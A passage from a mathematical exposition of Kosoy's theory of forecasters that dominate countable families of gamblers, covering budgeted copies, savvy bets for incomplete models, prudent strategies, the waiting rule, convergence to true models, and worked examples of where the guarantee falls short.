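In the third round, A can afford only $0.03/p$ shares, because it loses $p$ on each share if the bit is 0. The total order is zero when $0.03/p = \tfrac12(p-0.4)$, which gives a price of about 0.516. After that round A no longer trades, and any price from 0 to 0.4 stops B from selling, so B makes no further profit.

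### Every budget at once

A fixed budget can cut off a good gambler too early. Some gamblers lose 50 units before they start to win, and how much they lose may depend on the observations, so no single budget suits every case. Kosoy therefore runs a copy of each gambler with every whole-number budget $b = 1, 2, 3, \dots$ and gives the copy with budget $b$ the weight $1/b^3$. Counted at these weights, the copies together can lose at most

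$$\sum_{b=1}^\infty \frac{1}{b^3}\cdot b = \sum_{b=1}^\infty\frac{1}{b^2} = \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64.$$

Weights of $1/b^2$ would be too large, because the possible losses would then add up to $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$, which is infinite.

To see that a forecaster that dominates the combined copies also dominates the original gambler, take a sequence on which the original's possible losses always stay below some whole number $b_0$. Every copy with a budget of $b_0$ or more then places exactly the original's bets. Let $w$ be the total weight of these copies, which is positive. The combined copies have bounded losses, so by domination their possible winnings never exceed some number $C$. The copies with smaller budgets may have lost money, but at most $\pi^2/6$ in total. Therefore

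$$w \times (\text{the original's total}) \le C + \frac{\pi^2}{6},$$

and the original's winnings are bounded as well.

Because each gambler has copies with different budgets, a losing gambler leaves the market gradually. Suppose gamblers A and B both have copies with every budget, and every bit is 0, so A keeps losing and B keeps winning. The table leaves out the rounds in which a copy of A places its last, reduced bet.

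| What the original A would have lost so far | Weight of A's remaining copies | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 | 1.202 | 0.600 |
| Between 1 and 2 | 0.202 | 0.475 |
| Between 2 and 3 | 0.077 | 0.434 |
| Between 10 and 11 | 0.0045 | 0.402 |

After a large loss $L$, the remaining weight is roughly $1/(2L^2)$, whereas in a Bayesian mixture a model's weight relative to a rival's halves with every extra bit of loss. Although no 1 ever appears, the price in the table approaches 0.4 and stays above it, because neither gambler sells below 0.4. It would take a third gambler to push the price lower.

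### Pooling the gamblers

Kosoy's result about domination covers any list of gamblers $G^0, G^1, G^2, \dots$, one for each whole number.

**Theorem A.1.** For every countable family of gamblers, there is a forecaster that dominates all of them.

To prove it, she replaces each gambler with its budgeted copies and then adds up the results, giving gambler number $k$ the weight $1/(k+1)^2$. Each budgeted gambler can lose at most $\pi^2/6$, so the whole pool can lose at most

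$$\sum_{k=0}^\infty \frac{1}{(k+1)^2}\cdot\frac{\pi^2}{6} = \frac{\pi^4}{36}\approx 2.71.$$

Only gamblers 0 to $n$ take part at step $n$. Without this rule, pooling the orders would mean adding infinitely many of them, and the sum might not converge because gamblers further down the list could place larger and larger orders.

The late start causes a small problem that Kosoy's proof does not address. Suppose that gambler 10 would have won 1,000 units before it joins the pool at step 10. If its budget counts those winnings, a copy with a budget of 1 can go on to lose 1,001 units. The pool would share these losses without having received the winnings, and the limit of 2.71 could fail. We can fix this by first making gambler $k$ place no bets before step $k$, and then applying the budgets. On any given sequence, this removes finitely many bets with a finite total payoff. So the modified gambler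 has bounded losses or bounded winnings exactly when the original does, and a forecaster that dominates one dominates the other.

The pool is a single gambler with continuous bets, so Lemma A.1 and the selection rule give a forecaster against which it never gains anything. For any gambler $k$ in the pool,

$$\frac{1}{(k+1)^2}\times(\text{total of gambler } k) \;+\; (\text{weighted total of the others}) \;\le\; 0.$$

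The other gamblers can't have lost more than $\pi^4/36$ in total, so the first term can't exceed that. Gambler $k$'s budgeted winnings therefore have a finite upper bound, which is higher for gamblers further down the list. So the forecaster dominates the budgeted gambler and, by the argument about copies, the original gambler too.

The market with A and B failed here because, without budgets, nothing limits the second term, and one gambler can win forever at another's expense.

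### Why the list must be countable

Every gambler needs a positive weight, and the weights must have a finite sum. If they add up to 1, at most 10 gamblers can have a weight of 1/10 or more, at most 100 can have a weight of 1/100 or more, and so on. Every gambler belongs to at least one of these finite groups, so there can be only countably many gamblers.

No other proof could avoid this limit, because the theorem is false for some uncountable families. One such family has a gambler for each infinite sequence of bits $z$, who always buys one share in the next bit of $z$, whatever the price. These bets don't depend on the forecast, so they are continuous. For any forecaster, let $z$ be the sequence built against it, in which every bit had a forecast probability of at most 1/2. When the observations are $z$, the gambler for $z$ gains at least 1/2 in every round, so the forecaster does not dominate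 the whole family.

The rule with the sharp switch at 1/2 wins in the same way, but it computes each bit of Dawid's opponent from the forecast, whereas the gambler for $z$ has the right bits built in. The continuity requirement in Lemma A.1 excludes the sharp-switch rule, and a countable list can't contain a gambler for every possible $z$.

A countable list can include every gambler that a computer program can implement. But Theorem 1 is also limited to countably many incomplete models, because each model needs its own gamblers.

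## Gamblers that profit when an incomplete model is true

Suppose that a model implies the next number in a sequence is odd, and that the forecast gives odd numbers a total probability of 0.7. A contract that pays one unit if the next number is odd then costs 0.7. If the model is true, the contract is certain to pay, so a gambler who buys it gains 0.3 without needing to know which odd number will come.

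To prove Theorem 1, Kosoy gives each incomplete model gamblers that buy contracts that are underpriced according to every distribution in the model. An early informal sketch, *Towards learning incomplete models using inner prediction*, describes a market with a share for every continuous function of the observation sequence. A share's final value can be any number, not just 0 or 1. A trader for an incomplete model buys a share when its price is below its expected value under every distribution in the model.

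### Finding a contract that is too cheap

The right contract is obvious for the odd numbers but less so for the noisy sensor. The sensor's model requires each of the observations 0, 1 and 2 to have a probability of at least 0.1. Suppose the forecast gives them probabilities of 0.04, 0.06 and 0.90. A contract that pays one unit on a 0 costs 0.04 and is worth at least 0.1 under every member of the model, so it guarantees an average gain of at least 0.06. A contract that pays one unit on either a 0 or a 1 is better, because it costs 0.10 and is worth at least 0.20, which guarantees an average gain of at least 0.10.

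We can picture the search for such a contract geometrically. The distributions over three outcomes form a triangle. A contract's expected payout is a weighted sum of the three probabilities, so the distributions that give it the same expected payout lie on a straight line. If the forecast gives the contract a lower expected payout than every distribution in the model does, one of these lines separates the forecast from the whole model.

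If the model is closed and convex, such a line exists for every forecast outside it. The Hahn-Banach theorem extends the result to spaces with infinitely many dimensions, such as the space of distributions over infinite sequences.

Kosoy also needs to know how large the guaranteed gain can be. Let $r$ be the distance from the forecast to the model. The points less than $r$ away from the model form a larger convex set, which still does not contain the forecast. By the Hahn-Banach theorem, some linear function is greater everywhere in this larger set than at the forecast. If we start from any member of the model and move in the direction in which the function falls fastest, we can go almost a distance $r$ before leaving the larger set, and the function falls by almost $r$ times its norm. It is still greater there than at the forecast, so its value at every member of the model must exceed its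 value at the forecast by at least $r$ times its norm.

A contract of size $s$ can therefore guarantee an average gain of about $sr$. The gain may be slightly smaller, because in infinitely many dimensions the linear function might not be the expected payout of any contract. Kosoy uses Goldstine's theorem to find a contract of no greater size whose expected payout is as close as needed to the function's value at every distribution.

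### Savvy bets

The gambler should bet more when the forecast is further from the model, and it should stop when the forecast is close enough. Kosoy fixes a tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$ and calls a bet $\beta$ savvy if it meets two conditions for every forecast $\mu$, where $r$ is the distance from $\mu$ to the updated model:

- **Limited size.** The contract never pays more than $r-\varepsilon$ or less than $-(r-\varepsilon)$. If $r \le \varepsilon$, it pays nothing at all.
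- **Guaranteed gain.** If $r > \varepsilon$, then for every distribution $\nu$ in the updated model,

$$\mathbb{E}_\nu[\beta(\mu)] - \mathbb{E}_\mu[\beta(\mu)] \;\ge\; \tfrac12\,(r-\varepsilon)\,r.$$

The left-hand side is the contract's true expected value minus its price, if $\nu$ is the true environment. A contract of size $r-\varepsilon$ could guarantee almost $(r-\varepsilon)r$, so the definition requires only about half of what is possible. Kosoy's proof starts with a linear function of size $\tfrac34(r-\varepsilon)$, which is at least $\tfrac34(r-\varepsilon)r$ higher at every member of the model than at the forecast. Replacing the function with a contract reduces this difference by at most $\tfrac1{16}(r-\varepsilon)r$ at the member and at most the same amount at the forecast. The remaining difference is at least $\tfrac58(r-\varepsilon)r$, which is more than the definition requires.

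For a concrete case, suppose there is one new bit in each round, and the model says that a 1 always has a probability of at least 0.7, whatever came before. To keep the numbers simple, let the distance between two forecasts be the difference between their probabilities of a 1. (For a single bit, the Kantorovich-Rubinstein distance would be two thirds of this.) Take a tolerance of 0.1. If the forecast $p$ is below 0.6, the gambler buys $0.6-p$ shares in a 1, and otherwise it buys nothing. When the true probability is $q \ge 0.7$, its average gain is

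$$(0.6-p)(q-p) \;\ge\; (0.6-p)(0.7-p),$$

which is at least twice the gain that the definition requires:

| Forecast $p$ | Distance from the model | Shares bought | Guaranteed average gain | Gain required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.2000 | 0.1000 |
| 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.0600 | 0.0300 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.0200 | 0.0100 |
| 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.0024 | 0.0012 |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
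| 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the forecast stays at 0.5. In each round the gambler buys 0.1 shares, so it gains 0.05 if the bit is 1 and loses 0.05 if the bit is 0. If the true probability of a 1 is exactly 0.7 in every round, the gambler gains 0.02 per round on average. The average total grows in proportion to the number of rounds, but the standard deviation grows only with its square root:

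| Rounds | Average total gain | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 1.45 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 4.58 |

After ten rounds, the gambler has about a 5% chance of being behind. After 1,000 rounds, it would be behind only if its total were almost 14 standard deviations below average.

If the model is false, the gambler may lose money. When the true probability is 0.4, it loses 0.01 per round on average, and its losses eventually exceed any limit. Domination then requires nothing of the forecaster. The gambler loses its influence on the forecast as its budgeted copies run out of money.

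### Making the bet continuous

A forecaster is only guaranteed to dominate a gambler whose bets vary continuously with the forecast. The one-bit gambler meets this requirement because it buys $0.6-p$ shares, a number that falls steadily to zero as $p$ rises to 0.6. With more outcomes, a gambler that always buys the best contract can violate the requirement.

The noisy sensor shows how. Suppose the forecast gives a probability of 0.04 to observation 0 and a probability $p_1$ close to 0.1 to observation 1. Consider a contract that pays one unit on a 0, $t$ units on a 1 and nothing on a 2, where $t$ is between 0 and 1. Its guaranteed average gain is

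$$0.06 + t\,(0.1-p_1).$$

The best contract changes abruptly from $t=1$ to $t=0$ as $p_1$ rises past 0.1.

But the gambler doesn't need the best contract. It can raise $t$ steadily from 0 to 1 as $p_1$ falls from 0.11 to 0.09. Its guaranteed gain then stays above 0.058, while the best contract would guarantee between 0.06 and 0.07. The definition of a savvy bet requires only half of the possible gain, so compromises like this easily qualify.

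In the general case, Kosoy uses a selection theorem that Nicholas Yannelis and N. D. Prabhakar published in 1983. For each forecast outside the tolerance, consider the contracts that meet both conditions for a savvy bet with something to spare. The theorem provides a choice of contract that varies continuously with the forecast if these contracts satisfy three requirements:

- There is at least one suitable contract for every such forecast. The Hahn-Banach argument provides it.
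- Any mixture of two suitable contracts is suitable. This holds because mixing two contracts also mixes their guaranteed gains, and the mixture is no larger than the larger of the two.
- A contract that is suitable for one forecast is suitable for all forecasts close enough to it. This holds because the contract has something to spare.

Roughly speaking, we can cover the space of forecasts with overlapping patches and use a single contract on each patch. Where patches overlap, we blend their contracts and change the proportions gradually, as the sensor gambler does between 0.09 and 0.11. The contract is zero once the forecast is within the tolerance, and it doesn't jump at the boundary because the limit on its size, $r-\varepsilon$, shrinks to zero there.

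An informal note, *On the computational feasibility of forecasting using gamblers*, compares forecasts to points on a landscape with a valley where the model is. The gambler's order is the downhill slope at the current forecast. For the one-bit gambler, the height of the landscape is $\tfrac12(0.6-p)^2$ when $p$ is below 0.6 and zero above it. Below 0.6, the downhill slope is therefore $0.6-p$, which is the number of shares the gambler buys.

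For incomplete models in general, the note suggests that the height is roughly a convex function of the Kantorovich-Rubinstein distance from the model. That distance can have corners, where its slope changes abruptly. The noisy sensor is a simple example, with a corner at $p_1 = 0.1$. The note proposes either smoothing the distance or allowing a gambler several possible bets at a corner.

The updated model also changes with the history, so the gambler needs a savvy bet for each history. Kosoy uses the Kuratowski-Ryll-Nardzewski theorem to choose these bets measurably, as she did for the safe forecasts. Here the argument requires the universally measurable sets, a wider class than the Borel sets. Every probability distribution on histories still assigns these sets a definite probability, so the gambler's expected winnings remain well defined.

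### Prudent strategies

A gambler with a positive average gain in every round may not get rich, because bad luck can outweigh the gains for a very long time if they are tiny compared with the bets. Kosoy therefore compares the gain with the amount at risk, which is the difference between the contract's highest and lowest payouts on the sequences that are still possible.

Let $S_n(y;\mu)$ be the contract that a betting strategy buys after history $y$, when the forecast is $\mu$. The strategy is prudent for a true environment $\mu^*$ if there is a constant $\alpha>0$ such that, for every $n$, every forecast $\mu$ and almost every history $y$ that $\mu^*$ can produce,

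$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu^*}[S_n(y;\mu)\mid y] - \mathbb{E}_\mu[S_n(y;\mu)] \;\ge\; \alpha\,\big(\max S_n(y;\mu) - \min S_n(y;\mu)\big).$$

In words, the expected gain is always at least a fixed fraction of the amount at risk.

Savvy bets form a prudent strategy whenever their model is true. The regular upper bound then contains the true environment's conditional distribution with probability 1, so the guaranteed gain applies to it. Suppose the forecast is outside the tolerance, and let $s$ be the contract's largest payout in absolute value. Since $s \le r-\varepsilon$ and $r>\varepsilon$,

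$$\tfrac12\,(r-\varepsilon)\,r \;\ge\; \tfrac12\,s\,r \;\ge\; \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,s.$$

The payouts lie between $-s$ and $s$, so the amount at risk is at most $2s$. The expected gain is therefore at least $\varepsilon/4$ of the amount at risk. If the forecast is within the tolerance, the gambler risks nothing, so the condition holds.

With a tolerance of 0.1, this guarantees an expected gain of at least 2.5% of the amount at risk. The one-bit gambler does better, with an expected gain of at least $0.7-p$ times the amount at risk. This lower bound is 20% when the forecast is 0.5 and at least 10% whenever the gambler bets.

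The strategy would not be prudent without the tolerance. With a tolerance of zero, the gambler would buy $0.7-p$ shares, like gambler A in the market with two gamblers. At a forecast of 0.69, its guaranteed gain would be only 1% of the amount at risk, and at 0.699 it would be only 0.1%. No single positive fraction would work for all forecasts.

### Waiting until earlier bets are nearly settled

In the one-bit example, the next observation settles each bet. But a contract can also depend on observations far in the future, and a gambler that keeps buying such contracts may risk too much at once.

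Suppose that under the model, each of bits 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on has a probability of at least 0.7 of being 1, whatever came before, and the other bits are unconstrained. Suppose also that the chosen distance gives full weight to a long enough period ahead for the gambler to bet on the next constrained bit in every round. The forecast for that bit is always 0.5, so the gambler buys 0.1 shares in it per round.

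The gambler makes 512 bets on bit 1,024, and then 1,024 bets on bit 2,048. Its stake doubles each time, so two losses in a row outweigh everything it could have won before. For example, it loses 76.8 units if it is wrong on bits 1,024 and 2,048, while winning on all the earlier bits would have earned only 25.55. If the true probability is exactly 0.7, then with probability 1 these pairs of losses never stop occurring, and they get larger each time. The gambler's losses are therefore unbounded even though the odds favoured every bet. The forecaster can then dominate the gambler while leaving its forecast at 0.5.

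Kosoy solves this with a waiting rule. Before each new bet, the gambler calculates the highest and lowest totals that its earlier bets could still produce. If these differ by more than 1, it waits. Otherwise it bets as its strategy prescribes. The strategy depends only on the history and the current forecast, but the waiting gambler must also track earlier forecasts, because they determined the prices of its earlier contracts.

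In the example, the waiting gambler makes at most 11 bets on any one bit. After ten bets of 0.1 shares, its possible totals differ by exactly 1, so it may place one more. It then waits for the bit to arrive, when it gains or loses 0.55. Its expected gain from the 11 bets is 0.22. From bit 32 onwards, it places the same 11 bets on each bit, so steady gains can accumulate without larger stakes.

A contract that depends on the whole future might never be completely settled, but the gambler can bet again once it is nearly certain of the payout. The possible payouts of a continuous contract get closer together as observations arrive. Suppose the contract's slope is at most 0.1 under a distance that gives each observation half the weight of the one before. After ten more observations, its possible payouts differ by at most $0.1 \times 2^{-10}$, or about 0.0001. The gambler's uncertainty about its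 old bets therefore always shrinks enough for it to bet again.

The waiting rule also limits the uncertainty in the total. A new bet starts only when the possible totals differ by at most 1. If no contract pays more than $s$ in absolute value, the new bet can widen this range by at most $2s$, so the possible totals never differ by more than $1+2s$. Some traders in logical induction similarly never hold more than one unsettled share in total, because a proof may take arbitrarily long to arrive.

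### Why steady gains outgrow random losses

Suppose a strategy is prudent for the true environment and its gambler follows the waiting rule. Let $Y_n$ be the amount at risk in bet $n$. The bet changes the gambler's total by at most $Y_n$ and adds at least $\alpha Y_n$ on average. Kosoy proves that if the amounts at risk add up to infinity, with probability 1 the gambler's winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded.

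To separate the guaranteed gains from luck, the proof takes the gambler's total and subtracts $\alpha$ times everything it has risked so far. The result is a submartingale, a random process whose expected next value is never below its present one. It can still fall because of bad luck, so the proof has to show that luck cannot cancel the guaranteed gains forever.

Next, Kosoy rescales the units so that no bet risks more than 1 and divides the bets into blocks. Each block ends as soon as its bets have risked at least 1 in total. The adjusted total can then change by at most 3 in a block. The Azuma-Hoeffding inequality, which limits the chance of a large fall in a process with bounded steps, gives

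$$\Pr\big[\text{the adjusted total falls by more than } k^{3/4} \text{ in } k \text{ blocks}\big] \;\le\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{k^{3/2}}{2\cdot 3^2\cdot k}\right) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\sqrt{k}}{18}\right).$$

Random losses over $k$ blocks are typically on the order of $\sqrt{k}$, so an allowance of $k^{3/4}$ eventually covers almost all of them. Yet it still grows more slowly than the guaranteed gains, which are at least $\alpha k$. When $\alpha = 0.2$, as it is for the one-bit gambler against a constant forecast of 0.5, the numbers are:

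| Blocks $k$ | Guaranteed gains $\alpha k$ | Allowance for bad luck $k^{3/4}$ | Bound on the probability of worse luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 31.6 | 0.57 |
| 625 | 125 | 125 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.004 |
| 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 31,623 | less than $10^{-24}$ |

Each block is ten rounds, so the first row covers the same 1,000 rounds in which the gambler gained 20 on average. The allowance of 31.6 is far larger than the actual standard deviation of 1.45 because the inequality has to hold for every process with steps of at most 3. A bound this loose is still good enough for a statement about the long run.

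The probabilities in the last column sum to roughly 650 over all $k$. Because this sum is finite, the Borel-Cantelli lemma implies that, with probability 1, the adjusted total falls by more than the allowance for only finitely many $k$. From some block onwards, the gambler is therefore always at least $\alpha k - k^{3/4}$ ahead of where it started, and this bound grows without limit.

When some bets are unsettled, the gambler's total may depend on observations that haven't been made yet. Kosoy therefore applies the argument to the expected value of the total, given the observations so far. The waiting rule keeps this expected value within a fixed distance of every total that is still possible, so if the expected value grows without limit, the lowest possible total does too.

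If the amounts at risk instead have a finite sum, the gambler can't lose more than that sum. So in either case, its possible losses are bounded with probability 1.

### From domination to convergence

Suppose the forecaster dominates the waiting gambler. The gambler's possible losses are bounded with probability 1, so domination implies that its possible winnings are bounded too. Its winnings would grow without limit if it risked an infinite amount in total, so the total amount it risks is finite.

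The gambler risks nothing while it waits, and the forecast might be wrong in exactly those rounds. But if the gambler's total risk is finite, it eventually stops waiting. From some step onwards, all its remaining bets together risk less than 1/2. As more observations arrive, the uncertainty about its earlier bets also falls below 1/2. The possible totals then differ by less than 1, so the gambler bets as its strategy prescribes in every later round.

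The expected gain from a bet can't exceed the amount at risk. The expected gains of the strategy therefore also have a finite sum, and they must approach zero. For savvy bets, the expected gain is at least $\tfrac12(r_n-\varepsilon)r_n$ whenever the forecast's distance $r_n$ from the model is greater than $\varepsilon$. If the distance kept returning to some value above $\varepsilon$, the gains could not approach zero. Hence, with probability 1,

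$$\limsup_{n\to\infty} r_n \le \varepsilon,$$

which means that for any number larger than $\varepsilon$, the distance eventually stays below it.

In the one-bit example, every forecast of 0.5 or lower gives the gambler an expected gain of at least 0.02. Infinitely many such forecasts would make the sum infinite, so there can be only finitely many. The same reasoning works for forecasts of 0.59 or lower, which give an expected gain of at least 0.0011, and for any other cutoff below 0.6. But the forecast may stay at 0.6 forever, because the gambler doesn't bet there.

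Kosoy adds gamblers with smaller tolerances to bring the forecast closer to the model. For the one-bit model, a gambler with a tolerance of 1/100 keeps buying until the forecast reaches 0.69, and one with a tolerance of 1/1,000 continues up to 0.699. Every model on the list gets a gambler for each tolerance $1, \tfrac12, \tfrac13, \dots$, and all of these gamblers follow the waiting rule. The distance between two distributions is at most 2, so all of these gamblers can make savvy bets of size at most 2.

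There are countably many models and countably many tolerances, so we can put all the gamblers on a single list. For example, the list can start with model 1 at tolerance 1, followed by model 1 at tolerance 1/2 and model 2 at tolerance 1, and continue so that every pair eventually appears. One forecaster dominates them all, by the theorem about countable families of gamblers. The list includes the gamblers of false models, but they can't prevent the forecast from approaching a true model, because the forecaster dominates each gambler separately.

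For any true model $M$ on the list and any positive whole number $k$, the gambler with tolerance $1/k$ ensures that, with probability 1, the limit superior of the distance between the forecast and the updated model is at most $1/k$. There are only countably many $k$, so with probability 1 the bound holds for all of them at once and the distance converges to zero, which is the conclusion of Theorem 1.

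## What the convergence guarantee does not cover

A forecast can satisfy Theorem 1 by approaching every true model on the list and still be poor, because an incomplete model may contain many bad forecasts. Kosoy gives no examples of this. The cases of free bits, nearly true rules, intersections and long-run frequencies are deductions from her definitions, as are the repairs for them, and are not results from her paper.

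### Bits that the model leaves open

Suppose the copying rule is the only model on the list, and two forecasters always give probability 1 to the second bit of each pair copying the first. Forecaster 1 gives every first bit a 0.9 probability of being 1, and forecaster 2 gives it a probability of 0.1. Both are at distance zero from the updated model at every step, so the conclusion of Theorem 1 holds for both. After a million pairs, their probabilities for the next first bit still differ by 0.8.

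Domination doesn't favour either of them, because the copying rule's gamblers never bet against a forecast at distance zero.

The difference matters if we count losses. When every bit is 1, the losses per pair are:

| Forecaster | Loss per pair, in bits | Learns the copying rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian mixture of hypotheses A and B | 1.00 | No |
| Forecaster 1 | 0.15 | Yes |
| Forecaster 2 | 3.32 | Yes |

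Forecaster 2 uses the rule that the mixture never learns, but its loss is more than three times as large. A forecaster that assigned probability 1 to a 0 at every first bit would also satisfy the theorem, and its loss would be infinite after a single observation.

To learn about the first bits, the forecaster needs a true model of them. Adding hypotheses A and B to the list as complete models wouldn't guarantee anything, because both are false on the sequence of all ones. But each has a true half. The true half of B, the claim that every first bit is 1, is an incomplete model. If the list contains this model and the copying rule, the forecast for every upcoming bit converges to 1.

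### A rule that fails once in a hundred pairs

If every model on the list is false, Theorem 1 guarantees nothing. Domination still applies, because it holds on every observation sequence.

Suppose bits come in pairs, and the second bit of each pair copies the first with probability 0.99, regardless of earlier bits. The rule that the second bit always copies the first is then false, because with probability 1 some pair eventually breaks it. If this rule is the only model on the list, a forecaster can remain certain of every copy and still dominate the rule's gamblers, because they never bet against the rule. That forecaster gives probability zero to an outcome that occurs in about one of every hundred pairs.

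The rule's gamblers do prevent errors in the other direction. To keep things simple, let them bet only on the next copy, and measure distance by the difference in probability. At a price $p$ below $1-\varepsilon$, the gambler with tolerance $\varepsilon$ buys $1-\varepsilon-p$ shares in a copy. Its average gain is

$$(1-\varepsilon-p)(0.99-p).$$

If $\varepsilon$ exceeds 0.01, the second factor is above $\varepsilon-0.01$ whenever the gambler bets, so the strategy is prudent even though its model is false. The gambler with tolerance 1/99 is on the list, so with probability 1 the forecast for a copy eventually stays above 0.989. Gamblers with tolerances below 0.01 may buy at prices above 0.99, where they lose money on average.

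So the false rule still pushes the forecast up to about 0.99, but nothing keeps it from going all the way to 1. For that, we need models that allow some failures. For every rational number $q$ between 0 and 1, add two models to the list:

- Given everything before it, each second bit copies the first with probability at least $q$.
- Given everything before it, each second bit copies the first with probability at most $q$.

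These sets are convex because a mixture of distributions that satisfy such a bound also satisfies it. There are only countably many rational numbers, so the theorem still applies.

When the true probability is 0.99, the first model is true for every $q$ up to 0.99, and the second is true for every $q$ from 0.99 upwards. The forecast has to approach all of these true models, so its probability of a copy converges to 0.99. The same argument works for an irrational probability, because there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to it on both sides. If the probability instead varied between 0.98 and 0.995 in some unknown way, the forecast would end up in that range but might not follow the changes within it.

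The repair requires the rule to have a 1% probability of failing in each pair, not just to fail in 1% of pairs overall. If the rule fails in every hundredth pair, the true probability of a copy in those pairs is zero, so "at least $q$" is false for every positive $q$. A model of the schedule itself would work, but someone has to put it on the list.

### Two true models and their intersection

When several models are true, the forecast approaches each of them separately. If the updated models are the same at every step, it also approaches their intersection, which is the set of distributions that satisfy all of them. This is because the space of forecasts is compact, so forecasts that approach two fixed closed sets with a point in common also approach the intersection. For example, suppose the copying rule is true and each first bit is 1 with probability at least 0.7. Then the forecast probability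 that the next pair is 11 can't stay indefinitely below any number smaller than 0.7.

The conclusion can fail if the models change with time. Let each observation be $a$, $b$ or $c$, and suppose the list contains two models, each of which has to hold after every history:

- **Model 1:** $P(a) = \tfrac13$.
- **Model 2:** at time $n$, $P(a) = \tfrac13 + \dfrac{P(b)-\tfrac16}{n}$.

If both are true, the fraction in model 2 must be zero, so $P(b)=\tfrac16$. The only possible probabilities for $a$, $b$ and $c$ are therefore $(\tfrac13,\tfrac16,\tfrac12)$.

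Now consider a forecaster that always gives the probabilities $(\tfrac13,\tfrac12,\tfrac16)$. It satisfies model 1 exactly. Under model 2, a probability of $\tfrac12$ for $b$ would require $P(a)$ to be $\tfrac13+\tfrac1{3n}$, which is very close to the forecast when $n$ is large. The table gives the largest difference in probability for any event about the next observation, compared with the nearest member of each set:

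| Time $n$ | Difference from model 1 | Difference from model 2 | Difference from the intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1667 | 0.333 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.0303 | 0.333 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.0033 | 0.333 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.333 |

Each model is a straight line in the triangle of distributions over three outcomes, and the two lines cross at the true probabilities. The angle between them shrinks as $n$ grows, so a point far from the true probabilities can be close to both lines.

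This forecaster gives $b$ a probability of 1/2 forever, although $b$ occurs only a sixth of the time. The gamblers can't correct it, because model 1's gamblers never bet and each of model 2's gamblers makes only finitely many bets. The forecast eventually gets close enough to model 2 that the gambler for any given positive tolerance stops betting. The forecaster therefore dominates all the gamblers of both models.

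Adding the intersection to the list as a third model solves the problem, because its gamblers keep betting until the forecast for $b$ approaches 1/6. More generally, we can add the intersection of every finite group of models. A countable list has only countably many finite groups, so the new list is still countable. The intersection of the regular upper bounds of the models in a group meets all three conditions, so we can use it as the regular upper bound of the group's intersection.

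The guarantee does not cover the intersection of every infinite group of models. For each $k$, take the model that observation $k$ is a 1 and the model that observation $k$ is a 0. A finite group of these models does not restrict any observation after the last one it covers, so every forecaster converges to its intersection. But an infinite group can fix every bit, so every infinite sequence of bits is the intersection of some such group. No forecaster can learn all these sequences, because they include the one built against that forecaster. We can add only countably many of these infinite intersections to the list.

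### Long-run frequencies

Suppose we know only that the long-run frequency of ones is 1/2. The corresponding incomplete model contains every distribution under which this happens with probability 1. It is convex and excludes many environments, such as a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, yet Theorem 1 is empty for it. Every regular upper bound contains all the distributions that are consistent with the history:

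1. Take any history $y$ and any distribution $\nu$ over the sequences that begin with $y$.
2. For each $k$, let $\nu_k$ follow $\nu$ for the next $k$ bits and then toss a fair coin forever. The first bits don't affect the long-run frequency, so $\nu_k$ belongs to the model. It gives $y$ probability 1, so conditioning on $y$ leaves it unchanged. The coverage condition therefore puts $\nu_k$ in the regular upper bound at $y$.
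3. As $k$ grows, $\nu_k$ approaches $\nu$. The regular upper bound is closed, so it contains $\nu$ too.

For example, suppose the forecast is that all remaining bits will certainly be 1. One member of the model predicts ten more ones and then fair coin tosses, so it is within $2^{-10}$, or about 0.001, of this forecast under the halving distance. Other members are arbitrarily close to the forecast, so its distance to the model is zero.

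A stricter version of the claim has consequences at definite times. Suppose that from the hundredth bit onwards, the share of ones so far stays between 0.4 and 0.6. If half of the first $n$ bits are ones, more than $n/4$ further ones in a row would break this rule. As $n$ grows, the restriction moves further into the future, and its effect under the halving distance shrinks to zero. The effect lasts only if the forecast horizon grows in proportion to $n$. For example, if the distance gives full weight to the next $n$ observations, the forecast of endless ones stays 2/3 away from the model whenever half of the bits so far are ones.

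We can also approach the problem through the gamblers, which don't have to belong to a model. Consider a gambler that starts with one unit of money and always spends in proportion to its current wealth $K$. At a price $p$ for a 1, it buys $\varepsilon K$ shares, where $\varepsilon$ is at most 1/2. If the bit is $y$, its wealth becomes

$$K\,\big(1+\varepsilon(y-p)\big).$$

Its wealth never reaches zero, so it can't lose more than its first unit. A forecaster that dominates it must therefore keep its wealth below some number $C$. Since $\ln(1+u)\ge u-u^2$ when $u\ge-\tfrac12$, it follows that after $n$ bits

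$$\frac1n\sum (y-p)\;\le\;\varepsilon+\frac{\ln C}{\varepsilon n}.$$

In the long run, the frequency of ones can't exceed the average forecast by more than $\varepsilon$. A second gambler that sells instead of buying gives the same bound in the other direction. If the list contains both gamblers for each $\varepsilon = \tfrac12, \tfrac13, \tfrac14, \dots$, the difference between the average forecast and the frequency of ones tends to zero on every sequence. So if the long-run frequency is 1/2, the average forecast converges to 1/2.

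The gamblers can enforce this quickly. Suppose the forecast stays at 0.9 while half the bits are ones. The seller with $\varepsilon=\tfrac12$ multiplies its wealth by 1.45 after each 0 and by 0.95 after each 1. After ten zeros and ten ones, it has about 25 times its original wealth.

Similar gamblers could bet only on the first bit of each pair, which would rule out forecaster 2 on the sequence of all ones. But they test only averages. If the bits alternate 0, 1, 0, 1 and the forecasts alternate 1, 0, 1, 0, every forecast is certain and wrong, yet the average forecast equals the average bit, so neither the buyers nor the sellers make money.

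### From forecasts to actions

Forecasters 1 and 2 are equally good by the standard of Theorem 1, but relying on them would lead to very different decisions. Suppose someone can bet at even odds that the next first bit will be 1. The expected gain per unit staked is 0.8 under forecaster 1 and −0.8 under forecaster 2. The copying rule supports neither figure, and a single distribution doesn't show which of its probabilities come from a true model and which are arbitrary. Actions can also change later observations, whereas Kosoy's forecaster only observes a sequence.

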